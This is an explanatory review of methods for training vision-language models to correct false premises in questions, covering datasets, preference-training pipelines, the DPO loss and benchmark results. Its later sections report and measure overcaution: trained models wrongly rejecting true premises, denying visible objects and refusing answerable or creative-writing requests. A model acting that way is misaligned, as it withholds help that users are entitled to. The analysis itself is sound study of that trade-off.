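The first attempts used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4 write more than 400,000 instructions and answers for a training set called LRV-Instruction. GPT-4 worked from text alone. For most images, it received the image's size and the positions and captions of about 21 regions.

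Some of the instructions are "negative", meaning that they contain something false. There are three kinds:

- **Nonexistent things:** the instruction mentions an object, activity or interaction that the picture lacks, such as a hot-air balloon.
- **Wrong attributes:** it misdescribes something real, such as the colour of a woman's clothes.
- **Wrong knowledge:** it changes a name, date or event taken from a caption.

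For the first two kinds, GPT-4 had to write six misleading instructions per picture and explain what was wrong with them. Ten experts who checked 500 items from the whole set found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl and used GPT-4 to grade the accuracy of answers from 0 to 10. mPLUG-Owl's score rose from 4.2 to 8.9 on instructions about nonexistent things, from about 2.5 to 6.5 on wrong attributes, and from about 2.6 to 6.3 on wrong knowledge. GPT-4 may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, but three human experts also preferred the fine-tuned model to the five others they compared.

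*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tried the data on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 12,000 examples, half of them negative. The model's failure rate rose from about 45% to 74% on valid questions about invalid images, which it should decline to answer. This was a single training run, but it suggests that learning to reject false questions doesn't teach a model to notice other reasons for not answering.

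*See, Say, and Segment* gave each false premise its own correction. The researchers started with true descriptions of objects in photographs and had GPT-3.5-turbo change one element of each. "A cat on the chair" could become "a dog on the chair" or "a cat under the chair". The original description then supplies the correction, such as that there is no dog on the chair, but there is a cat. The researchers cleaned up only the format of the results, so an edited description could happen to be true, for instance if a dog was also on the chair.

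These pairs also taught the model a shortcut. When a user asked for the left bookshelf in a picture without any bookshelf, a model trained to correct every false description answered that there was one on the right. It had apparently learned to reverse the usual edits instead of using the image. The researchers therefore added queries about random absent objects, with a plain rejection as the target answer. In the final mixture, 70% of the examples came from the set of true and edited descriptions, 20% were ordinary questions about images, and 10% came from the set with random objects. The first group had nine true descriptions for every false one.

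The trained model detected 67.9% of the false descriptions in one test set. LISA, an earlier model for outlining objects, detected none because it always outlined something. LISA was built on a general model, LLaVA, and lost the ability to reject false descriptions when it was trained to outline objects. Part of the trained model's gain therefore came from restoring that ability. When the researchers had an unmodified LLaVA check each description before LISA outlined anything, the two models together detected 58.8%.

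The trained model also suggested better corrections. GPT-4 scored how closely they matched a true description of the intended object, and the average on the same test set was 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the pair. The paper's claim that the model's feedback was helpful up to 67% of the time seems to rest on this score, which measures similarity rather than how many users were helped.

### Generating pictures with known absences

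Antidote, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed alongside CP-Bench, doesn't need ready-made corrections. It needs pictures for which the researchers know what is present and what is missing. The pictures come from the same process as the generated half of CP-Bench, which could produce the picture of the bus like this:

1. **Caption.** A language model, DeepSeek-V2, cleans up captions from CC3M, a large collection of captioned images from the web. It then shortens each one to fewer than 15 words and removes abstract ideas, giving something like "A red bus waits at a stop".
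2. **Lists.** DeepSeek-V2 lists the objects in the scene (a bus and a sign) and some plausible absent objects (a car and a traffic light). It then checks its own work, for example to make sure that the two lists don't conflict.
3. **Picture.** An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, draws the caption, with the second list as the negative prompt.
4. **Check.** A detector, Grounding DINO, searches the picture for every object on both lists. If it finds a car, the car comes off the absent list. If it can't find the sign, the sign comes off the present list. The researchers discard the picture if either list is now empty.
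5. **Questions.** DeepSeek-V2 writes questions about the remaining objects, such as "What brand is the car?" and "What colour is the bus?"

The aim is to include images that show only one of two things that usually appear together, such as a speedboat and a bridge. If every street in the training data had a car, a model could do well by assuming there was one, but that assumption fails when the data includes streets without cars.

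In their supplement, Wu and colleagues give a threshold of 0.25 for the regions the detector proposes, which is low enough to let through many weak matches. This makes the absent list safer, because even a weak match for a car removes it from that list. But a mistaken match can also leave an object on the present list that isn't in the picture. A "true-premise" question about that object would have a false premise, and training would reward the model for accepting it.

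### Letting the model correct itself

The model that is to be trained now answers each question twice. The first time, it sees only the picture and the question. The second time, the prompt also states the relevant fact, in the form "Given the fact that …, please answer". The second answer becomes the preferred one and the first becomes the rejected one. These invented examples show what can happen:

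| Question | First answer | Fact added to the prompt | Second answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What brand is the car?" | "It is a Toyota." | There is no car. | "There is no car in the picture." | Kept |
| "What colour is the bus?" | "I can't see a bus." | There is a bus. | "The bus is red." | Kept |
| "What colour is the bus?" | "The bus is red." | There is a bus. | "It is a red bus." | Dropped |

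The finished training example contains the picture, the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the added fact. The model therefore has to learn to prefer "There is no car in the picture" from the picture and question alone, which are all a real user will give it.

In the last row, the two answers mean the same thing, so preferring one would teach the model only a different phrasing. To filter out such pairs, Wu and colleagues convert both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and drop the pair if the embeddings are too similar. This removed about 15% of the samples. The filter is imperfect, because "The bus is red" and "The bus is blue" may have very similar embeddings although the difference matters.

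Self-correction is cheap, and it produces answers in the model's own style. It also has three weaknesses:

- The model may ignore the added fact. It could answer "It is a Toyota" the first time and "It is a Honda" the second, and training would then favour one invention over another.
- The fact says little when the premise is true, because the question already implies that there is a bus. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected only about 2% of the true premises in CP-Bench, as its published precision and recall imply. Few of its true-premise pairs can therefore have contrasted an answer with a denial. In most of them, both answers probably accepted the bus and differed in some detail on which the added fact had no bearing.
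- The researchers don't choose the form of the correction. Models trained with Antidote gave replies along the lines of "I cannot answer, as there is no car", which correct the user but don't mention the bus.

### How the preference loss works

Wu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences. That reinforcement learning method trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to the original model.

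DPO removes the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best possible model under a given reward r is:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives to that answer. Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how strongly the model is tied to the original. Solving for the reward gives:

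r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can supply. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

The symbols have these meanings:

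- x is the picture and the question, without the added fact.
- y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y. The θ stands for the weights that training changes.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original model.
- β is a positive constant, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

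Training lowers the average of L over all the pairs.

Suppose the original model gives "It is a Toyota" a probability of 20% and "There is no car in the picture" a probability of 1%. At the start, the model in training is identical to the frozen copy, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

After some training, the preferred answer has risen from 1% to 8% and the rejected one has fallen from 20% to 5%:

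- The preferred answer's ratio is 8, and log 8 ≈ 2.08.
- The rejected answer's ratio is 0.25, and log 0.25 ≈ −1.39.
- The difference is about 3.47, and multiplying by β gives 0.347.
- σ(0.347) ≈ 0.586, so the loss is −log 0.586, or about 0.535.

The correction is now more likely than the Toyota answer, but the loss has fallen only slightly, so training keeps widening the gap between them. With β = 1, the same change would have reduced the loss to about 0.03, and training would have almost stopped widening the gap. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the original model.

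The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It would also be 0.535 if the correction had fallen from 1% to 0.5% and the Toyota answer from 20% to about 0.3%. Most of the probability would then be on answers outside the pair, and the loss does not measure whether those answers are good. SFT only makes the given answer more likely, since it trains on no rejected answer.

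### Antidote's mixture and its gains

Wu and colleagues generated all four types of question for each of the roughly 10,000 pictures that passed the check. After dropping the near-identical pairs, they sampled 20,000 for training:

| Type of question | Number | Facts added for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| False-premise | 5,000 | The object is missing |
| True-premise | 5,000 | The object is there |
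| Existence | 2,000 | The object is, or isn't, there |
| Description of the whole picture | 8,000 | The caption and both lists of objects |

The training data includes true-premise questions because training on false premises alone made the model too cautious in early experiments. The existence and description questions target object hallucination that occurs without a misleading question.

The researchers trained three LLaVA models, each on its own pairs of answers. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These are the correction rates on the test half of CP-Bench:

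| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.0% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9.6% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 74.3% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B went from correcting 48 of the 500 false premises to correcting about 390. The paper gives this gain as 69.7 percentage points, but it is 68.7. The row for the trained 7B model also contains an error. It lists both precision and recall as 73.1%, which would make F1 73.1% as well, but it gives F1 as 78.4%. The error is probably in the precision, because a precision of 84.5%, the figure printed under accuracy, would produce the listed F1.

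Even with these slips, the improvement is far too large to be noise. It also carried over from generated pictures to the real ones in the test half. The questions changed less between training and testing, because DeepSeek-V2 wrote both the training questions and the candidates for the test questions, using the same prompt. A model could have learned to associate that style with false premises, so the gain may be smaller on questions from real users.

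Training on false-premise questions seems to matter more than preference training in general. Two earlier methods, HA-DPO and SeVa, also train LLaVA-1.5-7B on preferred and rejected answers, but neither was designed to handle presuppositions. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the model corrected 2.4% of false premises after HA-DPO and 14.3% after SeVa.

### What HalluVL-DPO changes

Khayatan and colleagues followed Antidote's pipeline to build their training method, HalluVL-DPO, but replaced DeepSeek-V2 with GPT-5-mini. They kept about 27,000 generated pictures and made more than 100,000 questions for each of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Most of their changes address weaknesses in the pairs.

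**False hints.** Antidote adds only true facts. Khayatan and colleagues also add false ones, to produce worse answers. They first ask the model the colour of the bus, and its normal answer, "The bus is red", becomes the preferred answer. They then add a false claim to the prompt that there is no bus. If the model now answers "There is no bus in the picture", that becomes the rejected answer. True-premise pairs can therefore contrast an answer with a denial, even for a model that would never have denied the bus without the false hint.

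For some true-premise questions, GPT-5-mini receives the question and the correct answer and writes a plausible answer that gets an attribute wrong. In one example, the correct answer is that the lights on some skyscrapers are mainly blue and white, and the rejected answer is that they are red and yellow. Both answers imply that the lights are there, so the model has to learn to tell them apart by looking at the colour, and becoming more likely to accept or deny that objects are present doesn't help.

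**Hints on both sides.** When only one of the two answers to a description request had a hint, the answers also differed in length. Qwen2-VL-7B's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its rejected ones 185. DPO rewards any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the model learned to be brief, and after training on such descriptions alone, its captions were more than 70% shorter. When the preferred answer had an accurate hint and the rejected one a misleading hint, the averages were 106 and 103 tokens.

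A third procedure for making description pairs keeps the two descriptions even closer in length. The researchers take one of the model's own descriptions, replace a sentence with an opening such as "The image shows a car", and let the model continue from there. They use the result as the rejected description. The training set contains equal numbers of pairs from all three procedures.

**Weights.** GPT-5-mini scores how much the two answers in a pair differ:

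| Score | Difference between the answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost the same meaning | "The bus is red" and "It is a red bus" |
| 2 | Same objects, different details | "It is a Toyota" and "It is a Honda" |
| 3 | One mentions an object that the other doesn't | "There is no car, only a bus" and "It is a Toyota" |

The pair's score is then divided by the average score for that type of question, and its DPO loss is multiplied by the result. If false-premise pairs average 2.5, a pair that scores 3 has a weight of 1.2 and one that scores 1 has a weight of 0.4. Without the division, false-premise pairs, which often score 3, would count for more than true-premise pairs.

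The weights reduce the harm from pairs like the Toyota and the Honda, but they don't remove it. The scorer is given only the two texts, so its score can't show whether a difference is an improvement. A pair in which the preferred answer includes a made-up object would also score 3.

The final training set again has 20,000 pairs. About 3,300 are false-premise, 3,300 true-premise, 4,000 existence, 6,000 description and 3,300 wrong-attribute pairs, a ratio of 5:5:6:9:5. False-premise questions make up a sixth of the set, compared with a quarter in Antidote.

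Khayatan and colleagues also rebuilt Antidote for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because its training data and trained models were not public. They tested one version with the original settings and another with the best settings from a search. These are the correction rates:

| Model and training | CP-Bench | HalluScope |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Antidote rebuilt, original settings | 27.7% | 39.9% |
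| Antidote rebuilt, searched settings | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| HalluVL-DPO without weights | 71.2% | 83.5% |
| HalluVL-DPO with weights | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 19.2% | 58.0% |
| HalluVL-DPO without weights | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| HalluVL-DPO with weights | 75.0% | 82.8% |

HalluVL-DPO greatly improved both models, but the table gives little reason to think it teaches correction better than Antidote does. With searched settings, the rebuilt Antidote corrected more false premises than HalluVL-DPO on CP-Bench and slightly fewer on HalluScope. Changing the settings made a much bigger difference than changing the method. The researchers also chose settings partly for their gains on hallucination benchmarks, so the best results are somewhat inflated if those benchmarks included the ones in the table.

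The weights also have a smaller effect than the Qwen2-VL-7B results suggest. For LLaVA, where the weighted and unweighted versions used the same training settings, the weights added only 2.3 percentage points on CP-Bench and 1.1 on HalluScope. The gap for Qwen2-VL-7B was 11.6 points on CP-Bench, but its two versions used different training settings.

### Rewarding the model for its reasoning

Li and colleagues, who built the JBA dataset, first used SFT to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on answers that begin by examining the premise. They then applied reinforcement learning through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Each answer earns rewards for its format, correctness and reasoning, with a language model grading the reasoning. The reasoning reward is meant to stop the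 model from reaching the right answer through reasoning that contradicts it.

The paper doesn't report a correction rate, but we can calculate one from its other scores. On the whole JBA test, overall accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5%, the share of the model's rejections that were justified rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, and the share of its acceptances that were justified rose from 70.9% to 74.9%. These figures mean the model corrected about 64% of false premises before training and 70% afterwards. This gain is much smaller than LLaVA's, partly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B started from a much higher rate. JBA also tests wrong counts, relations and written text, not just missing objects, and a model that misreads a sign can't correct a false premise about it, even if it has been trained to object.

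## Checking whether training has made the model over-cautious

Wu and colleagues included true-premise questions in Antidote's training mixture because training on false-premise questions alone had made a model overly "cautious". They give no figure with this remark and don't describe the caution, so the model may have been denying that visible objects were there, refusing to answer, or hedging.

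If every training question that presupposes an object is about a missing one, the preferred answer is always a denial, such as "There is no car in the picture". The model can then satisfy all the preference pairs by becoming more likely to deny that the object in a question is present, without relying more on the picture. Including true-premise questions in training should prevent this, because a denial is the wrong answer to them. To check whether it does, researchers have to ask the model true-premise questions before and after training and compare the results.

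### Antidote's results on true premises

The wrongful rejection rate, W, on CP-Bench's 500 true-premise questions follows from the published precision and recall, as it did for GPT-4o:

| Model | Correction rate before | Correction rate after | W before | W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9.6% | 78.3% | 2% | 9% |
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 74.3% | 7% | 19% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B rejected about 10 of the 500 true premises before training and 46 afterwards. LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B's rejections rose from about 34 to 96. Rejections increased even though a quarter of the training questions had true premises. The increases are too large to be chance, but a smaller test might have missed them. With 50 true-premise questions, the 13B model's rejections would have risen only from about one to about five.

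Precision can rise even as a model becomes over-cautious. After training, the 13B model was more than four times as likely to contradict a user whose premise was true, yet its precision rose from 82.8% to 89.5% because justified rejections increased even faster than unjustified ones. Anyone looking only at precision would wrongly conclude that the model had become more careful about when to object.

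The third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had a W of 2% before training and either about 13% or about 31% afterwards, depending on how the error in its published row is corrected. The precision was probably 84.5%, which gives the lower figure. A precision of 73.1% and a recall of 84.5% would fit the published F1 equally well and give the higher one.

Some of the increase in W may come from objects that are labelled as present but are missing from the picture. Once a model has learned to object, it starts to reject questions about these objects, and it is right to do so. If about 5% of the objects labelled as present were really missing, as in the audit of PVFH-Bench, this would explain about 3 percentage points of each model's increase. That is nearly half of the increase for the 13B model but only a quarter for the Mistral model. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has published an error rate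 for CP-Bench. Looking at the pictures behind the new rejections would settle the question.

### A second test of the same trade-off

Khayatan and colleagues report accuracy on true and false premises separately, which makes the trade-off easier to see. The table shows their results on CP-Bench, together with how often each model said "yes" when asked directly about a present object in HalluScope:

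| Model and training | False premises corrected | True premises accepted | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 0.54% | 100% | 94.85% |
| Antidote rebuilt, original settings | 27.70% | 90.27% | 93.68% |
| Antidote rebuilt, searched settings | 78.51% | 70.54% | 94.85% |
| HalluVL-DPO without weights | 71.22% | 75.54% | 87.35% |
| HalluVL-DPO with weights | 73.51% | 72.43% | 84.30% |
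| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 19.19% | 87.97% | 93.32% |
| HalluVL-DPO without weights | 63.38% | 75.27% | 93.40% |
| HalluVL-DPO with weights | 75.00% | 69.59% | 92.03% |

Every version that corrected more false premises than the original model also accepted fewer true ones. LLaVA never rejected a true premise before training, but it rejected about 30% of them after the rebuilt Antidote training with settings chosen by search. Qwen2-VL-7B already rejected 12% before training, and this rose to 30% after weighted HalluVL-DPO training.

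Training made the models more likely to object, but it also greatly improved their ability to tell true premises from false ones. If they had simply learned to deny everything, C − W, the correction rate minus the wrongful rejection rate, would have been near zero. For LLaVA, it rose from less than 1 percentage point to 49 with the rebuilt Antidote and 46 with weighted HalluVL-DPO. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it rose from 7 points to 45.

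Training a model to correct the last few false premises can also make it reject more true ones. For LLaVA, the weights in HalluVL-DPO raised the correction rate on this test by 2.3 points but lowered acceptance of true premises by 3.1 points. The weighted version of Qwen2-VL-7B gained about twice as much in correction as it lost in acceptance, although its other training settings also differed.

These figures combine denials with refusals, because Khayatan and colleagues' judge counts both as rejections. This may partly explain why the rebuilt Antidote looks more over-cautious here than the models in Wu and colleagues' own results. The training data, judge and perhaps the questions also differed.

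### When the caution spreads to existence questions

Weighted HalluVL-DPO also made LLaVA more inclined to answer "no" to direct questions. LLaVA recognised 84.30% of present objects, down from 94.85%, so it missed about three times as many as before. Its accuracy on plausible absent objects rose from 58.5% to 81.3%. Overall accuracy improved because this gain was larger than the loss on present objects. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the loss on present objects was only about one percentage point.

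A separate experiment links this loss to the choice of training pairs. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on three sets of 9,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the preferred and rejected answers contrasted:

| Training pairs | Present objects recognised | False premises corrected (HalluScope) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.85% | 5.85% |
| Same objects, different details | 88.40% | 64.00% |
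| One answer mentions an object that the other doesn't | 74.65% | 81.05% |
| Half of each | 80.77% | 79.45% |

Training on the high-contrast pairs improved correction the most but also reduced recognition the most. Khayatan and colleagues explain that in many of these pairs the preferred answer denies that an object is present, so training on them alone rewards saying "no". Training on the mixed set kept nearly all of the gain in correction and avoided some of the loss in recognition.

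The rebuilt Antidote with searched settings recognised 94.85% of present objects, the same share as the original model, even though it rejected almost 30% of true premises in CP-Bench. The two tests use different pictures, so this doesn't prove that the model denied objects it could recognise. HalluScope allows a closer comparison because it includes both a direct question and a false-premise question about the same absent object. The model correctly denied 53.9% of the plausible absent objects when asked directly, but it rejected 81.8% of the premises about them. So on at least 27.9% of the pictures, it rejected a premise about an object but answered that the object was present when asked directly.

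Before training, LLaVA often did the reverse and accepted premises about objects whose presence it denied. Training seems to have taught it, at least in part, to object to questions that presuppose an object, regardless of what it recognizes in the picture. Some of the 28% may come from the judge's rule that an answer which doesn't mention the object counts as a rejection. But a model that objects because of a question's form will also object to true premises, and existence questions can't reveal this because they don't presuppose the object.

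### Evidence that the harm is small

HaloQuest provides the most encouraging results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on VQA v2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs, and then trained them further on a mixture of VQA v2 and HaloQuest. They compared the models with versions trained on VQA v2 alone:

| Model | HaloQuest accuracy, VQA v2 only | HaloQuest accuracy, both | VQA v2 accuracy, VQA v2 only | VQA v2 accuracy, both |
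|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 (8B) | 11.2% | 33.9% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl1 (7B) | 9.7% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| MiniGPT4 (7B) | 10.5% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| MiniGPT4 (13B) | 18.3% | 35.5% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Human raters judged the HaloQuest answers, and a program checked whether the VQA v2 answers exactly matched the expected ones. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same or rose slightly in all four models.

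The trained models also did better than the original ones on HaloQuest's questions about subtle visible details. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 38.3% for BLIP2 and from 10.4% to 31.2% for the 13B version of MiniGPT4. These questions can be answered from the picture, so a model that had started rejecting every difficult question would have done worse. But the original models had none of this fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from the training on VQA v2.

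There are two reasons not to generalise from these results. First, the models handled only 21% to 33% of HaloQuest's false premises correctly after training. LLaVA trained using Antidote's original settings performed similarly, correcting 28% of false premises and wrongly rejecting 10% of true ones, but its wrongful rejections tripled when its correction rate reached 79%. Light training may cause little over-caution simply because it has little effect on the model. Second, the VQA v2 questions in the training mixture gave the models constant practice at answering the kind of question they were later tested on. This may well be a good way to prevent over-caution, but it means the test can't show whether the models would wrongly reject premises in other kinds of question.

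Wu and colleagues likewise found that Antidote did little damage to general ability. After training, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.8 and 2.6 points higher on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and slightly higher on two broader tests, MMBench and MM-Vet. On LLaVA-Wild, a set of open questions about varied pictures, the 7B model's score fell from 65.4 to 64.0 and the 13B model's from 70.7 to 70.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the trained models being "cautious" about uncertain or difficult questions, for which GPT-4, the judge, gave them lower scores.

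The losses are small, but LLaVA-Wild is the test in this group most likely to reveal over-caution. They are also hard to interpret, because the lower scores reflect a real fault if the pictures gave enough information to answer the questions, but if they didn't, the cautious answers were right and the judge was wrong to mark them down.

### Why general benchmarks can miss wrongful rejection

The results for Qwen2-VL-7B are the clearest case of a model passing general tests while becoming much more over-cautious. These are Khayatan and colleagues' scores before and after weighted HalluVL-DPO:

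| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, accuracy | 86.93% | 87.21% |
| ScienceQA, accuracy | 81.06% | 81.36% |
| MM-Vet, score | 64.60 | 66.93 |
| MME, perception score | 1,702 | 1,691 |
| MME, cognition score | 604 | 604 |
| CP-Bench, true premises accepted | 87.97% | 69.59% |

The MME perception score fell by less than 1%, and every other general score held steady or rose. Only the last row shows that the model rejected 30% of true premises, up from 12%.

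One reason is that ScienceQA, MMBench and POPE don't let the model reject a premise in its own words, which is the behaviour that the training changed. ScienceQA and MMBench use multiple choice, so a model that would otherwise deny that the bus is there has to pick one of the listed answers. POPE asks directly whether an object is present.

Averaging also hides losses. Suppose one in twenty questions in a benchmark is an open question about the details of an object, and the model now rejects an extra 20% of those. Its total score falls by one percentage point, which a two-point gain elsewhere would more than offset. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so even a real change of one point is only about two questions.

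Some scores can rise because of the same shift that causes over-caution. POPE is a good example. Half of its questions are about objects that are present, so the share of present objects that a model recognises, h, follows from its accuracy, A, and its F1:

h = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

In Wu and colleagues' results, LLaVA-1.5-13B had an accuracy of 84.15% and an F1 of 85.67% before training, so its h, the share of present objects it said were present, was 0.8567 × 0.1585 / 0.1433, or about 95%. Antidote raised accuracy to 88.93% and F1 to 88.99%, which gives an h of about 89%. For the 7B model, h fell from about 92% to 86%. These are estimates, because the published scores are averages over POPE's three schemes for choosing absent objects. But they suggest that both models missed more of the objects in the images after training. Their POPE scores still rose because they correctly said that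 many more of the absent objects were absent.

The same calculation gives no sign of such a loss after HaloQuest training. Wang and colleagues ran POPE on mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT4, and the rounded scores imply that after training mPLUG-Owl recognized present objects more often, and MiniGPT4 about as often or more often. This supports the view that HaloQuest training caused less over-caution, although the models also learned less from it about correcting false premises.

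General benchmarks are still worth running, because training can damage a model in ways unrelated to caution. Wu and colleagues found this when they varied how much LoRA could change LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the setting they chose, the model scored 65.4 on MMBench, slightly above the original's 64.3. When they doubled the size of the added weights, F1 on the development half of CP-Bench rose from 82.9% to 87.8%, but the MMBench score fell to 47.3. A researcher who looked only at CP-Bench would have chosen this version, despite its loss of general ability. Doubling the size again made the model collapse.

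Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt Antidote with settings chosen by search, and their version shows both problems. Its POPE score rose slightly, from 87.55% to 88.06%, while its MME perception score dropped from 1,493 to 1,220 and its MM-Vet score from 38.0 to 31.8. The drops showed that something had gone wrong, but not whether the model had lost knowledge, become worse at seeing or started rejecting valid questions.

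### How the balance depends on real questions

Whether a trained model helps depends on how often users' premises are false, which is probably far less often than in CP-Bench. LLaVA-1.5-13B after Antidote corrected 78.3% of false premises and rejected 9.2% of true ones. Suppose users ask it 1,000 questions and 2% of them have a false premise:

- There are 20 false premises, and the model corrects 20 × 0.783, or about 16.
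- There are 980 true premises, and the model wrongly rejects 980 × 0.092, or about 90.

So about 85% of the model's objections would be wrong. The balance changes as false premises become more common:

| Share of questions with a false premise | Right corrections per 1,000 questions | Wrongful rejections per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 90 |
| 5% | 39 | 87 |
| 10.5% | 82 | 82 |
| 20% | 157 | 74 |

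The two are equal when the share of false premises is W / (C + W), which is 0.092 / (0.783 + 0.092), or about 10.5%.

A developer deciding whether to train the model should also subtract the untrained model's counts from the trained model's. At the assumed 2%, the untrained model would have made about 2 right corrections and 20 wrongful rejections, so training adds about 14 right corrections and 70 wrongful rejections. At that rate, training is worthwhile only if leaving a false premise uncorrected is at least five times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That could be true for a blind user who acts on the answer, but probably not for someone asking about holiday photographs.

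The 2% is an assumption. Benchmarks can't supply the real rate, because their builders decide how many false premises to include. To measure it, developers would have to sample real questions with their pictures and have people check the premises. The rate probably varies between products. People who can see the picture will seldom presuppose something that isn't in it, but blind users and people who haven't looked closely may do so more often.

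The 9.2% is an equally uncertain estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues picked difficult questions for CP-Bench. If the trained model wrongly rejected only 1% of ordinary true premises, then in 1,000 questions it would wrongly reject about 10 true premises and rightly correct about 16 false ones, so most of its objections would be right.

Measuring such a low rate takes a large test. If a model rejects 5 of 500 true premises, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 2.3%. If 2% of questions have false premises, the model would wrongly reject between 4 and 23 true premises for every 16 false ones it corrected, so the test would not show which happens more often. Several thousand ordinary questions would give a much clearer answer.

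### Similar trade-offs when models learn to decline

Research on text-only models has found that a model trained to admit ignorance can do so too often. The numbers from this research can't be applied to false-premise training, because the work doesn't involve pictures and the model usually declines to answer instead of denying a premise. But the research does show that needless caution can easily go undetected by a measure.

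Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *R-Tuning*. They asked a language model every question in a training set, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. This could teach the model to express doubt about the kinds of question it tended to get wrong.

One of their measures was accuracy on the questions that the model was willing to answer:

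accuracy = correct answers / questions willingly answered

This accuracy measure ignores the questions that the model declines. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but answers only 10 of those and declines the rest. Its accuracy is 100%, although it declined 50 questions that it could have answered correctly. The other main measure, average precision, is higher when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model that became less confident about everything by the same amount would keep its score.

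A variant of R-Tuning could also train a model to express needless doubt. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the least consistent answers "unsure". If the model could correctly answer 80% of the questions, at least 30% of all the questions would be labelled "unsure" even though it could answer them. This does less harm than wrongly rejecting a premise, because the model still gives its answer before expressing doubt.

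More recent work also measures refusals of answerable questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented facts by removing from the training answers any claim that the model couldn't already recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses a second model to break each training answer into claims and write five questions about each. The model to be trained answers every question twice. If its answers don't support a claim consistently enough, the second model rewrites the training answer without that claim, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left.

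They compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary fine-tuning on three sets of text questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. In one of them, FalseQA, the unanswerable questions have false premises. In the other two, they contain invented words or concepts. The share of answerable questions refused follows from the published precision and recall in the same way as W:

| Test | Unanswerable refused, ordinary fine-tuning | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, ordinary fine-tuning | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
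|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| NEC (invented concepts) | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ (replaced nouns) | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

Needless refusals roughly doubled on all three tests. On FalseQA, needless refusals increased by more than justified ones, so accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%, though F1 rose from 67.4% to 68.7%. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the needless refusals and call the result a trade-off. Unlike Antidote, their method doesn't train on false premises, so the refusals on FalseQA are a side effect of teaching the model to stay within what it knows.

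General benchmark scores also did not show much of this change. The average over four tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and avoiding common misconceptions was only 0.9 points lower with Recall Rewrite than with ordinary fine-tuning. But the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in the instruction-following test, most of which asked for creative writing, which rarely depends on knowing facts. The researchers found these refusals only by examining the answers one by one.

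Another of their experiments suggests that the number of refusals in the training data isn't enough to predict over-caution. They made three training sets, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, that differed only in how many of the facts in the ordinary answers the model already knew. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model refused 214 times after training on known facts, 13 times after training on an equal mix and 4 times after training on unknown facts. The ordinary answers therefore affected how often the model refused, much as the true-premise answers in Antidote's mixture are supposed to.

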